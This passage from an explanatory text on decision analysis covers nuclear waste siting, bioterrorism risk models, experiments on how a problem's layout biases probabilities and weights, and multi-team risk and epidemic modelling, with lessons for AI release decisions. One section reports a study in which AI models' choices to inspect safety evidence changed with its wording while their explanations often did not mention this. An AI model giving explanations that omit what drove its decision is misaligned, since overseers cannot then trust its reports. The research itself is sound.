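The second case concerns where to bury the waste from American nuclear power stations. Under a 1982 law, the Department of Energy had to nominate at least five sites for an underground repository and recommend three of them for "characterization", a detailed investigation that included digging shafts. It nominated Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas, Davis Canyon in Utah and Hanford in Washington State.

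The department had first compared the sites in December 1984, using three simple ways of combining their rankings on different criteria. Reviewers, including a board of the National Research Council, criticised these methods. The Department of Energy's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) proposed a more formal replacement, multiattribute utility analysis. The analyst scores each site from 0 to 100 on each objective, such as safety or cost, and then takes a weighted sum:

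U(site) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Setting the weights is the hard part, because people find it difficult to say how important safety is compared with cost in general. The department therefore preferred to ask officials which specific combinations of outcomes they considered equally good. For example, if an official would accept $50 million of extra cost to prevent a certain number of injuries, the analyst can write an equation relating the two weights. The analyst also has to check that the value of doing better on one objective doesn't depend on the scores for the others, because a simple sum is valid only under that condition.

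*A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) describes the finished analysis, in which Yucca Mountain ranked first and Hanford last.

| Site | Rock | Rank in the analysis | Recommended for investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | Tuff (volcanic ash) | 1 | Yes |
| Richton Dome | Salt | 2 | No |
| Deaf Smith | Salt | 3 | Yes |
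| Davis Canyon | Salt | 4 | No |
| Hanford | Basalt | 5 | Yes |

Cost mostly determined this order. The estimates for building and running a repository ranged from roughly $7.5 billion at Yucca Mountain to $13 billion at Hanford, whereas the analysts expected all five sites to contain the waste very well after closure. The department's guidelines gave the most weight to long-term safety, but a large weight has little effect if the options score almost the same. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.8 and cost 0.2, and one site scores 99 on safety and 20 on cost while another scores 98 and 80. The second site wins by 94.4 to 83.2, although it is slightly less safe.

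On May 28, 1986, the Secretary of Energy announced that the president had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford. ExchangeMonitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) also reported that the department had indefinitely postponed work on sites for a second repository. In choosing the three approved sites, the department had passed over the site ranked second and included the one ranked last.

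There was a respectable argument for doing so. The Department of Energy had noted in the analysis that the three best individual sites might not be the best combination of three, because a combination can have properties, such as a diversity of rock types, that no single site has. Investigations are meant to find at least one site that works, and if two sites are likely to fail for the same reason, investigating both adds little to the chance of finding one.

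Suppose two salt sites each have an 80% chance of proving suitable, but whatever rules out one would also rule out the other. Investigating both still gives only an 80% chance of finding a suitable site. If a basalt site has a 60% chance, but its problems are unrelated to those of salt, investigating it and one salt site gives a chance of 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92%, so the best pair includes the site that is least likely to prove suitable on its own.

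This argument could justify choosing Hanford, but it has to be quantified. Keeney (1987), in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize for Selecting a Nuclear Repository*, said that the department had chosen its three sites without analysing them as a combination. He did that analysis and also questioned whether the department should investigate three sites at once. Each investigation would cost about $1 billion. If every site has an independent 80% chance of passing, investigating one at a time and stopping at the first success costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = $1.24 billion on average, compared with $3 billion for all three, but it causes delay if the first site fails. Keeney found sequential strategies that were better than the department's plan by the equivalent of roughly $1.7 billion to $2 billion.

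It is hard to tell how much either analysis influenced the department. *Where Should High-Level Nuclear Waste Be Stored?* (1985), a newsletter article from the December before the decision, reported that the department already ranked sites in Nevada, Texas and Washington as its leading choices. The department might have reached the same answer for good reasons, since its guidelines called for diverse rock types. It had also said that the method was not meant to decide the matter alone. Still, if no result of the analysis could have changed the choice, the analysis had no value as information for making it.

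At the end of 1987, Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain, the site that the analysis ranked first. The order resembled Keeney's advice to study one site at a time, but the law stopped work at the other sites without naming a second site to turn to if Yucca Mountain failed. The Texas Observer (1988) quoted a lobbyist who thought that Congress had taken the easy way out, and that studying one site at a time might make economic sense but made little technical sense. An Energy Department official told the newspaper that the programme's problems had become political rather than technical.

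Later events supported this official's view. The department spent several billion dollars studying Yucca Mountain, applied for a licence in 2008, and tried to withdraw the application in 2010 after years of opposition from Nevada, and the repository never opened. The 1986 analysis had scored each site as though choosing it would lead to a repository there, so it could not show that a slightly worse site in a more willing state might have been the better choice.

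### Treating an attacker as a chance event

The third case, which involves an opponent, is the Department of Homeland Security's first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006. It compared 28 biological agents, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, to help the government decide which threats to prepare for. Its results could inform spending on vaccines, detectors and research.

The assessment used a large event tree, which resembles a decision tree except that every branch is an event with a probability rather than a decision. The early branches covered the terrorists' choices, including which agent to use and how to release it. Later branches included whether the terrorists managed to produce the agent and whether the authorities caught them. Experts supplied the probabilities, and computer models estimated how many people each attack would kill or injure. Multiplying each attack's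 probability by its estimated casualties and adding up the results gave a risk for each agent. The department did not make its ranking public.

At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the method and published *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* in 2008. The committee thought the model was more complicated than the available evidence justified and did too little to help officials compare ways of reducing the risk. Its most important objection was that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, adapt to a country's defences, so a probability that experts assign before the government buys a vaccine may be wrong afterwards.

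A fictitious example shows how much this can matter. Terrorists can use agent A or agent B, and experts think there is a 70% chance they will use A. The government can afford either a vaccine against A or extra hospital capacity, which would help with either agent.

| Defence | Loss if A is used | Loss if B is used | Expected loss with fixed probabilities | Loss if the attacker picks the worse agent |
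|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 94 | 100 |
| Vaccine against A | 20 | 80 | 38 | 80 |
| Hospital capacity | 70 | 56 | 65.8 | 70 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine reduces the expected loss by 56, about twice the 28.2 reduction from hospital capacity. If the terrorists see the vaccine and switch to agent B, the vaccine reduces the loss by only 20, while hospital capacity reduces it by 30. The advice reverses, although the diseases and the cost of the defences are the same.

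The government's influence diagram correctly uses an oval for the terrorists' choice, since someone other than the government makes it, but wrongly omits an arrow from Defence to Attack. The diagram therefore assumes that defences have no effect on what terrorists do. This assumption exaggerates the benefit of a defence here, but it can also hide a benefit, because a model with a fixed rate of attacks cannot show that a defence deters some of them altogether.

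The committee wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries pursuing their own goals. One approach was to draw the attacker's choices as decisions in a tree, which the analyst solves by asking what would serve the attacker best. Another, called defender-attacker-defender optimisation, has three steps. The government invests in defences d, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack a, and the government then makes the best response r it can. The government looks for the investment that achieves

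min over d of max over a of min over r of Loss(d, a, r)

This also makes strong assumptions. It describes an attacker who knows about every defence, can carry out any attack and wants to do as much damage as possible. Real terrorists may know less and may prefer a method they have used before. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues replied to the critics and defended event trees as one useful method among several.

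An intermediate model would let the probability of each attack depend on the defences without assuming a perfect attacker. In the example, the vaccine remains the better purchase if the terrorists still use agent A at least 24% of the time after the government buys it. It would therefore be useful to ask the experts how readily terrorists would switch agents, a question the original event tree gave no reason to raise.

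The department produced further assessments after the review, but no large biological attack has tested its ranking. Even an attack would show only what one group chose on one occasion. Analysts could use evidence from unseeded hurricanes to correct the Stormfury analysis, but they may never have comparable evidence for rare attacks by people who adapt, so the structure they choose at the start has more influence on the advice.

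### How these failures carry over

Changing one number at a time would have shown that the hurricane advice depended heavily on its inputs, but not that the analysts had misread the evidence from Debbie. It would have missed the main problem in the other two cases, which was that one model left out combinations of sites and the other left out the terrorists' reactions. All three failures have counterparts in decisions about releasing AI models.

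The hurricane analysts misread a drop in wind speed because they did not know how often such drops happened without seeding. A developer could make the same mistake during limited access. A month without incidents is good evidence of safety only if dangerous models usually cause incidents within a month, and a developer that has never released a dangerous model may not know whether they do. More months without incidents would then make the developer more confident without giving it much better evidence that the model is safe.

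The lesson about combinations of waste sites also applies to tests of AI models. If the two tests that individually catch the largest number of dangerous models both miss the same kind of danger, a developer that can run only two would do better to replace one with a weaker test that catches that kind.

Other analyses also left out how people would react to a decision, as the model with no arrow from Defence to Attack did. Coastal residents might have built more houses once the government could weaken storms, and Nevada fought the repository after Congress chose Yucca Mountain as the site. The running example omits misusers and rivals entirely. Game models of attackers who use AI include some of these reactions, but the analyst still has to decide whose reactions to include. Having several teams model the problem separately, as epidemiologists have done, makes it more likely that at least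 one will think of people the others left out.

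## Experiments on how a problem's layout changes the answer

The hurricane, waste and bioterrorism analyses differed in both their facts and their diagrams, so comparing them cannot show how much the diagram alone matters. Psychologists have tested the effect of layout by giving different groups of people the same facts arranged differently. If layout made no difference, the groups' answers would differ only by chance.

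### Causes missing from the list

Engineers draw fault trees, which sort the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) tested whether people notice when some branches are missing.

One group of experienced garage mechanics saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They estimated how many of 100 hypothetical cars that would not start belonged under each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. This group should have moved all the cars from the missing branches into "all other problems", but they increased that category by only about half the right amount and assigned the rest to the branches they could see. College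 students were even less sensitive to the omissions.

This experiment bears on the chance nodes of an influence diagram. An analyst who worries about small worlds can add a state called "something else" to cover whatever the listed states leave out. That is better than omitting it, but the mechanics' answers suggest that people will give this state too low a probability.

One explanation is that people don't think of causes the tree leaves out. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations, that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to and that they trust the tree to be complete. They concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that unclear branches could add to it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared experts with laymen and found that people who knew more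 about the subject were less biased, but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

### Equal shares of whatever is listed

Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. They asked people for the probability that a business school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford inside that single category did not raise its probability, but giving each of them its own category did, even though people presumably had not forgotten schools such as Harvard.

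Fox and Clemen propose that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call the result partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the list partitions the possibilities. It affects the probabilities people assign to the states in a chance node, even if the list of states is complete.

Some of their participants were experts in decision analysis. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in a chapter of *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, describe how members of the Decision Analysis Society, an association of academics and practitioners, forecast the society's membership five years ahead. Half gave probabilities for four ranges up to 1,000 members and one above, while the others gave them for one range up to 1,000 and four above. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first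 group and 27% in the second.

A second experiment asked MBA students to predict where two stock indexes would stand at the end of the year. The students rated their knowledge of the American NASDAQ at a median of 7 out of 10 and knew nothing about the Jakarta index.

To compare these results, it helps to have a simple model. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes judged probability as a weighted mixture of what a person believes about the event and an equal share for every category:

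judged probability = λ × equal share + (1 − λ) × belief

The layout has no effect if λ is 0 and fully determines the answer if λ is 1. For the society's members, moving from one list to the other raised the equal share by 60 percentage points, from 20% to 80%, and the median answer by 15 points, so λ = 15/60 = 0.25. The same calculation works for the students, although it is rough because it compares medians from different groups.

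| Who judged, and what | Equal share in each layout | Median answer in each layout | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision analysts: more than 1,000 members | 20%, 80% | 12%, 27% | 0.25 |
| MBA students: NASDAQ at 4,000 or below | 25%, 75% | 25%, 50% | 0.5 |
| MBA students: Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25%, 75% | 25%, 75% | 1 |

A gap like the one between the analysts' two answers could change whether the developer in the running example should release its model publicly. Suppose its experts put the probability of danger at 12% when a questionnaire gives one list of possible outcomes and at 27% when it gives another. Without a test, limited access is the best option at both figures. After a clear test result, though, the developer should release the model publicly if it started from 12% but stick to limited access if it started from 27%.

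The wording of a question can suggest a different list of possibilities. Fox and Rottenstreich asked students in 2003 for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, and the median answer was 30%. When they asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would fall on a Sunday, the median was 15%, close to one in seven. The first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't), and the second suggests seven, one for each day.

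The effect is real, but it may be smaller than these early experiments suggested. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans online. The two groups' median answers to the weather question were about 24% and 15%, and their means differed by 0.25 standard deviations, compared with an estimated 0.55 in the original study. For a question about a job applicant's chances, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, close to the original 0.47.

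Ding and Feldman did not find that the wording affected what people chose. Participants could take $10 for certain or $50 if IBM's share price rose more that day than any other in the Dow Jones index. In 2003, 23% took the bet when the wording suggested two possibilities, and 11% when it suggested one for each company. Ding and Feldman's figures were 21% and 24%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Layout may therefore distort the probabilities people report more reliably than it distorts their decisions. This is a problem for decision analysis because analysts calculate their advice from the reported probabilities.

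People also tend towards equal shares when they divide money, so layout can affect the options in a decision node. In another experiment that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, executive MBA students played a manager allocating a company's capital. They gave the American health-care business a median of 33% when they divided the money among three product divisions, but only 20% when they divided it among six regional subdivisions. The business was the same both times because the health-care division had only one subdivision. A developer dividing a testing budget among a list of dangers could easily make the same mistake.

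### Splitting an objective raises its weight

The value node can have a similar problem. In a multiattribute analysis like the one that compared the waste sites, the weights of two objectives split from one should add up to the original weight.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked business students who were evaluating hypothetical jobs to weight three objectives: job security, income and career opportunities. Each objective appeared either whole or split into two more specific ones, which made eight layouts, and a different group of students saw each layout. One group gave job security a weight of 0.30. Another group saw it split into "stability of the firm" and "personal job security", and gave these weights of 0.20 and 0.24, a total of 0.44.

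Splitting the objective raised its weight by nearly half, and the bias appeared with several methods of asking for weights. The students did not just give everything the same weight, since about 80% of them gave the most important objective more than three times the weight of the least important when they had at least four to consider.

A shift of this size can reverse the advice. Suppose a developer scores two release options out of 100 on benefits and safety. Public release gets 80 for benefits and 20 for safety, and limited access gets 50 and 75. If safety has a weight of 0.30 and benefits have the rest, public release wins by 62 to 57.5. If splitting safety into "misuse" and "accidents" then raises its total weight to 0.44, limited access wins by 61 to 53.6. The scores are made up. Neither weight follows from the facts about the model, and I have no view on which is right.

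### Objectives that people leave out

Weber and his colleagues gave their participants the objectives, whereas Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked whether people can list their own. They ran three studies with MBA students. Two were about choosing a business school, which the participants had already done, and one was about choosing a summer internship, which they were doing at the time.

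In each study, participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked those that were relevant, and marked which of these they had already written down.

| Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives ticked | Already written down | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
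| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, people missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant, including many that were important to them. In the second study, participants ranked their top ten objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these participants, 35% had missed the objective they ranked first, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. In the internship study, participants rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had written down.

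Bond and his colleagues tested whether a long list makes almost anything look relevant by adding an invented objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. It scored only 2.9, so participants were not rating everything highly. A stronger objection to the findings is that some items on the master list overlapped. For example, "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers" are arguably the same objective, and someone who wrote down only one of them has not forgotten much.

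These omissions affect which outcomes feed into the value node. An outcome with no arrow into that node cannot affect the advice, however accurate the probabilities are. The running example has a single payoff figure, and nobody has listed what it covers. A developer might remember revenue and misuse but forget users who come to depend on a service it may later withdraw.

### How much the remedies help

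The internship participants still missed more than half of their objectives, even though they had a week to think, received a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people.

More specific prompts worked better. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, first asked students why they had left out objectives when choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% said in effect that they had thought too narrowly and 36% that they had not thought enough. In three experiments on possible remedies, participants then listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when the researchers gave them the names of categories to think about, or warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to find more. Sample objectives, or a challenge without the warning, helped less.

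Longer lists of objectives can also distort the weights. If a prompt produces five versions of safety and one of cost, people will probably give safety too much weight because of the splitting bias. An analyst can reduce this effect by grouping related objectives before anyone assigns weights, although the choice of groups is also a layout choice.

Asking people for a range of probabilities instead of a single number may not remove the effect of layout. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes two studies in which untrained people gave lower and upper probabilities, and the number of listed categories still influenced their answers. This matters for the advice to calculate the value of information across every probability that the evidence allows, because the layout may have shifted the whole range.

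Another remedy is to compare answers from several partitions. This reveals the bias, but averaging the answers does not necessarily remove it. The average of the Decision Analysis Society's two medians is 19.5%. If the mixture model above is right, the members' underlying belief was (12 − 0.25 × 20) / 0.75, or about 9%, which is lower than either median. Both lists would then have pulled the answers upwards, so averaging could not cancel the error. The Jakarta index answers cannot be corrected at all, because λ is 1 and the answers carry no information about what people believed.

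Learning more about the subject reduces the bias toward equal shares. In an experiment by See, Fox and Rottenstreich, people watched shapes flash on a screen and then estimated how often each had appeared. Participants who saw more repetitions, more slowly, were less influenced by the number of categories, but some influence remained. A developer assessing a new kind of danger is likely to have little experience to move its estimates away from equal shares.

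### When AI models decide whether to look

The same questions arise when AI models make the decisions. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, put four models in the role of a manager about to launch an AI product, such as a hospital triage assistant. Each model could first inspect safety evidence, often at a price, or launch at once. In an influence diagram, inspecting the evidence adds an informational arrow to the launch decision.

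The test, called SAFE, has 900 scenarios, and each model went through all of them five times. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a cancelled one scored 0. Tafveez varied the chance that inspection would reveal a problem, its severity, the penalty for inspecting, and the description of the evidence. The table gives the share of runs in which each model inspected.

| Model | All runs | Chance of a problem: 10%, then 70% | Severity: negligible, then high |
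|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | Near 100% at both | 85%, near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 60%, 81% | 51%, 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 60%, 74% | 39%, near 100% |
| o3 | 48% | 40%, 53% | 15%, 89% |

Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points, much less than severity did. The price of inspection also had a large effect. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspection was free and carried no obligations. At a price of 60 points, the inspection rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3.

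Tafveez contrasts the weak effect of probability with the models' explanations, which nearly always compared expected costs and benefits. But an ideal decision maker might not respond to probability much more strongly than the models did. Suppose that problems of medium or high severity always make a launch fail, and milder ones never do. Inspecting for a severe problem is then worth 150 points times its probability, because it replaces a loss of 150 with a cancelled launch. At 10% that is 15 points, which justifies a price of 0 or 10 but not 30 or 60. At 70% it is 105 points, which justifies all four prices.

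Inspection would therefore rise from half of the severe cases to all of them, and would not change in the mild ones. The average rise over both is 25 points, not far above Sonnet's 21. The prompts do not specify how often each kind of problem causes a failure, so other assumptions would give other figures. Still, a small average effect of probability does not by itself show bad reasoning.

The models' responses to presentation are harder to defend. Tafveez described the evidence in three ways: as a named report that was available, as a report that might exist somewhere in the records, and as background records that might contain something relevant. The description made no difference in 74% to 97% of matched scenarios. All four models inspected slightly more often when they had to search for a report than when they were offered one, although a report that may not exist should be worth less.

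The description mattered much more in close cases. For each model, Tafveez selected 25 cases in which the model had chosen not to inspect vague background records, then presented the evidence as a report instead. The models then chose to inspect in 48% to 80% of these cases, but only 20% to 68% of their explanations mentioned the change. These percentages apply only to cases chosen for their sensitivity, and the new description also required some rewording of the stated probability and severity. A developer that uses AI models to decide which safety evidence to collect should still test whether changing the description changes the decision, because the model's explanation may not mention that the description affected it.

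### From the laboratory to professional analysis

Most of the human participants were students or online volunteers who answered hypothetical questions in a few minutes. A professional analyst may spend weeks on a decision, ask for the same probability in several ways, and challenge inconsistent answers. We therefore cannot infer from these experiments how large the errors in a professional analysis will be. Even the λ of 0.25 for members of the Decision Analysis Society comes from a survey about the society's membership, and they probably work differently for a paying client.

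Expertise alone does not remove these effects, as the mechanics and the society's members showed. Ding and Feldman also cite a 2020 study in which researchers grouped job candidates by a characteristic, and experienced human-resources professionals then chose candidates who varied more on that characteristic. When a member of Bond's team interviewed 12 executives about the objectives of Seagate, then the world's largest maker of disc drives, their answers had omissions similar to the students'.

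The evidence on whether a financial stake reduces the effect of layout is mixed. Langer and Fox found that layout affected how people divided money among simple lotteries even when their own payment depended on the result. But Fox, Bardolet and Lieb cite a 1999 study of large conglomerates, which found that managers spread capital less evenly across divisions when they owned more of the company. Higher stakes may have made them think harder, but office politics could also explain the result, since managers with little at stake may prefer to keep every division happy.

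Fischhoff and his colleagues could measure what the mechanics overlooked because they had removed the branches themselves. Professional analysts cannot do this for a new AI model, because nobody has a complete fault tree for one. A developer can compare the answers that different layouts produce, but it cannot calculate how much is missing from all of them.

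## Independent teams modelling the same problem

Researchers can find out more directly how much a professional analysis depends on the analyst by giving several expert teams the same problem, letting them use their usual methods, and comparing their answers. Every team starts from the same facts, so differences between their answers come from the choices the teams make.

Teams agree on levels if their figures are similar, for example if they all expect an option to cause about 50 deaths. They agree on rankings if they put the options in the same order. Someone choosing from a fixed list only needs to know which option comes first, so teams with very different figures may still give the same advice.

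### Engineers estimating the same risk

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, in Italy, ran a series of these exercises on probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how often a nuclear plant will fail and what would follow. Poucet (1991) reviewed four of them in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*. The four covered system reliability, human error, the sequence of events in an accident, and common cause failures, in which one fault disables several parts meant to back each other up.

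Ten teams analysed common cause failures in the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*. A contractor's report, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warned that analysts can get extremely pessimistic results if they misapply failure data from a system with one number of backups to a system with a different number. Fifteen teams from 11 countries took part in the exercise on human error. Poucet (1988) surveyed its methods in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*.

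In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) recall an early exercise on system reliability in which the teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread between their estimates. Anyone who had commissioned just one of the analyses and trusted its error range would have been overconfident.

Lauridsen and her or his co-workers ran a later project of this kind, called ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001.

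Seven teams from European companies, universities and government bodies analysed a real plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas, for a fertiliser factory. The plant kept up to 15,000 tonnes in one refrigerated tank and 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurised ones, and received ammonia by ship, truck and pipeline. The teams could visit the plant, received the same documents, and saw the answers to each other's questions.

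Six of the teams estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. For a break in one 10-inch pipe, their estimates ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million. Much of this gap arose because the teams understood the thing they were estimating differently. One team considered 10 metres of the pipe and others considered 900, and one assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year while others assumed constant use. The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

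| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | After the teams shared these inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Sharing inputs removed most of the disagreement about pipes, but much less of the disagreement about the loading arms. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team's new estimate was over 600 times its old one. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as mostly between 10-fold and 100-fold, but by their figures the spread was still more than 100-fold for four of the 11 accidents.

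The gap between estimates for the truck's loading arm came from a single team, which had split the accident into four causes, including a truck moving while still connected. Failure records existed for only one of the four, so the team guessed the others, and its guesses made up most of its total. Without this team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest. Its estimate isn't necessarily wrong, though, because by considering more causes the team may have noticed something the others missed.

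The teams also disagreed about what would happen in the accidents. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof gave way. The experts had no agreed account of the physics of ammonia spilling from a ship's tank onto water, and their estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%.

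Nobody could divide the total spread exactly between scenarios and data, because the teams' models contained different events and so could not all run on identical inputs. Lauridsen and colleagues instead rated each source of uncertainty from one star to five. Only the definition of the scenario received five stars. The failure rates of loading arms and pressurised tanks received four, and those of pipes received three. How the teams defined the scenario therefore mattered at least as much as their input data.

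The teams agreed more closely on rankings. At first, all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last, and four ranked the failure of the ship's loading arm first. After the recalculation, all six ranked the loading arm first, but two no longer ranked the truck's tank last.

The seventh team instead counted how many independent barriers would have to fail before an accident could happen, without considering how reliable each barrier was. It ranked accidents involving the truck's tank among the most likely and those involving the ship's loading arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' order. The other six teams therefore agreed partly because they shared a method.

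Disagreement about levels did not affect every decision. For accidents with a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit was 10, so all the teams that calculated this risk found the plant intolerable. They agreed because the organisers had invented a dense population nearby, which put the plant far over the limit. The disagreement would have mattered more to a planner deciding how close to the plant people may live, because gas from a ruptured pressurised tank could kill people up to 570 metres away on one team's figures and 3,800 metres away on another's.

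### Choosing how to reopen during COVID-19

The ASSURANCE teams estimated the size of a risk, whereas epidemiologists have compared models to decide which action to take. For *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023), Shea, Borchering and colleagues recruited 16 groups with 17 models in 2020. The groups were given an imaginary US county of about 100,000 people that had closed its workplaces and schools early in the pandemic. They projected what would happen over six months under four rules for reopening non-essential workplaces.

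The groups submitted projections, discussed the anonymous results with a facilitator, then submitted again. The discussion exposed several misunderstandings. For instance, the groups first gave different numbers of days closed for the rule that kept workplaces closed throughout, because they had started counting on different dates. In the second round, they all gave the same number. The discussion also showed that one rule, reopening when cases fell to 1% of their peak, was so strict that in several models the county never reopened, so the organisers changed the threshold to 5%.

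The table gives the combined results, with every group weighted equally.

| When workplaces reopen | Fewer infections than with immediate reopening | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0% | 0 |
| Two weeks after the peak | 46% | 96 |
| When cases fall to 5% of the peak | 66% | 129 |
| Not within six months | 82% | 184 |

The groups' projections of infections differed widely, but every model ranked immediate reopening as the worst option for infections, and most ranked the other options in the same order. Shea and colleagues had not expected this agreement, given how little anyone knew then about the effects of closures. They looked for an assumption that would change which option was best and did not find an obvious one.

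The models' rankings agreed partly because the options lie along one scale, from less closure to more, and in any model where people infect each other at work, more closure should mean fewer infections. The models could therefore produce very different epidemic sizes and still rank the options in the same order. Ranking the options by days closed reversed that order, and the models could not determine how many avoided infections would justify another month of closure. An official weighing infections against closure needs to know how many infections to expect under each option, which a ranking does not show.

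Levels also mattered for hospitals. The median peak in hospital patients was similar whether the county stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak. But with 200 beds, the county had an 11% chance of running out if it stayed closed and a 34% chance if it reopened. These figures combine all the models. The uncertainty in a typical single model was less than half of the combined uncertainty, much as each team's error range had been too narrow at Ispra.

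Shea and colleagues compared the projections with deaths in 84 real counties of similar size that had stayed closed. The median was 48 deaths, against a projected 73, and the middle half of the counties fell well within the projected range. This is good evidence about the level of deaths under one option, but it does not test the ranking of the options because the comparison includes no counties that reopened.

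### Thirty-seven models of Ebola

Projections of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa varied so much that people questioned whether models were any use. In *Essential information* (2017), Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues asked whether the differences affected what anyone should do. They rewrote 37 published models in the same software and used them to simulate an outbreak that began with 10 infectious people in a population of 10,000. Without any intervention, the models' average projections ranged from 184 to 9,887 cases.

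They then tested five measures, assuming that each changed the relevant rate by 30%. Making funerals safer was the best measure in 22 models, because mourners can catch Ebola from a body. Reducing transmission in the community was best in 10 and among the top two in 33. Sending more patients to hospital was not the best measure in any model.

Li and colleagues also calculated what it would be worth to know which model was right. Let C(a, j) be the number of cases under action a if model j is correct, and let pⱼ be the probability that it is correct, which they set equal for all the models:

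Value = min over a of Σ pⱼ C(a, j) − Σ pⱼ × min over a of C(a, j)

The first term is the number of cases if the government has to choose one action for all the models. The second is the average number if the government learns which model is right and then takes the best action for that model. The difference is the value of perfect information about which model is right. If the same action is best in every model, this value is zero, however much the projections differ.

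For the Ebola models, resolving all the uncertainty would reduce cases by 11%. Learning only which type of structure was right, such as whether a model should treat funerals separately, would achieve 82% of that gain. Learning only whether the epidemic would be small or large would achieve 12%, because the epidemic's size, which had caused most of the argument, had little effect on the choice of action.

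This result needs some care because the 37 models' rankings were not all independent. Only 15 of the models represented funerals separately. For the others, Li and colleagues estimated the share of transmission that happened at funerals, using averages from the eight most detailed models. As a result, each measure aimed at transmission, including safer funerals, reduced it by its own fixed percentage across the 17 simplest models, so their rankings of those measures could hardly differ.

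Safer funerals ranked first in 22 models, but 21 of those did not represent funerals. Reducing community transmission ranked first in six of the eight most detailed models. Some of the apparent value of learning the right model structure may therefore come from how the researchers filled in what the models left out. They acknowledge that these choices may have made the comparison less fair.

The ranking also depended on the assumption that every measure was equally effective. If a government could reduce community transmission by 50% while the other measures still achieved 30%, community measures would be best in 32 models instead of 10, which changes the advice in more than half of the models. A follow-up, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019), added such practical uncertainties to the analysis.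 Learning more about the disease was most valuable when the budget was large, but when it was tight, learning how well the measures would work in practice was equally valuable.

### When the objective changes the ranking

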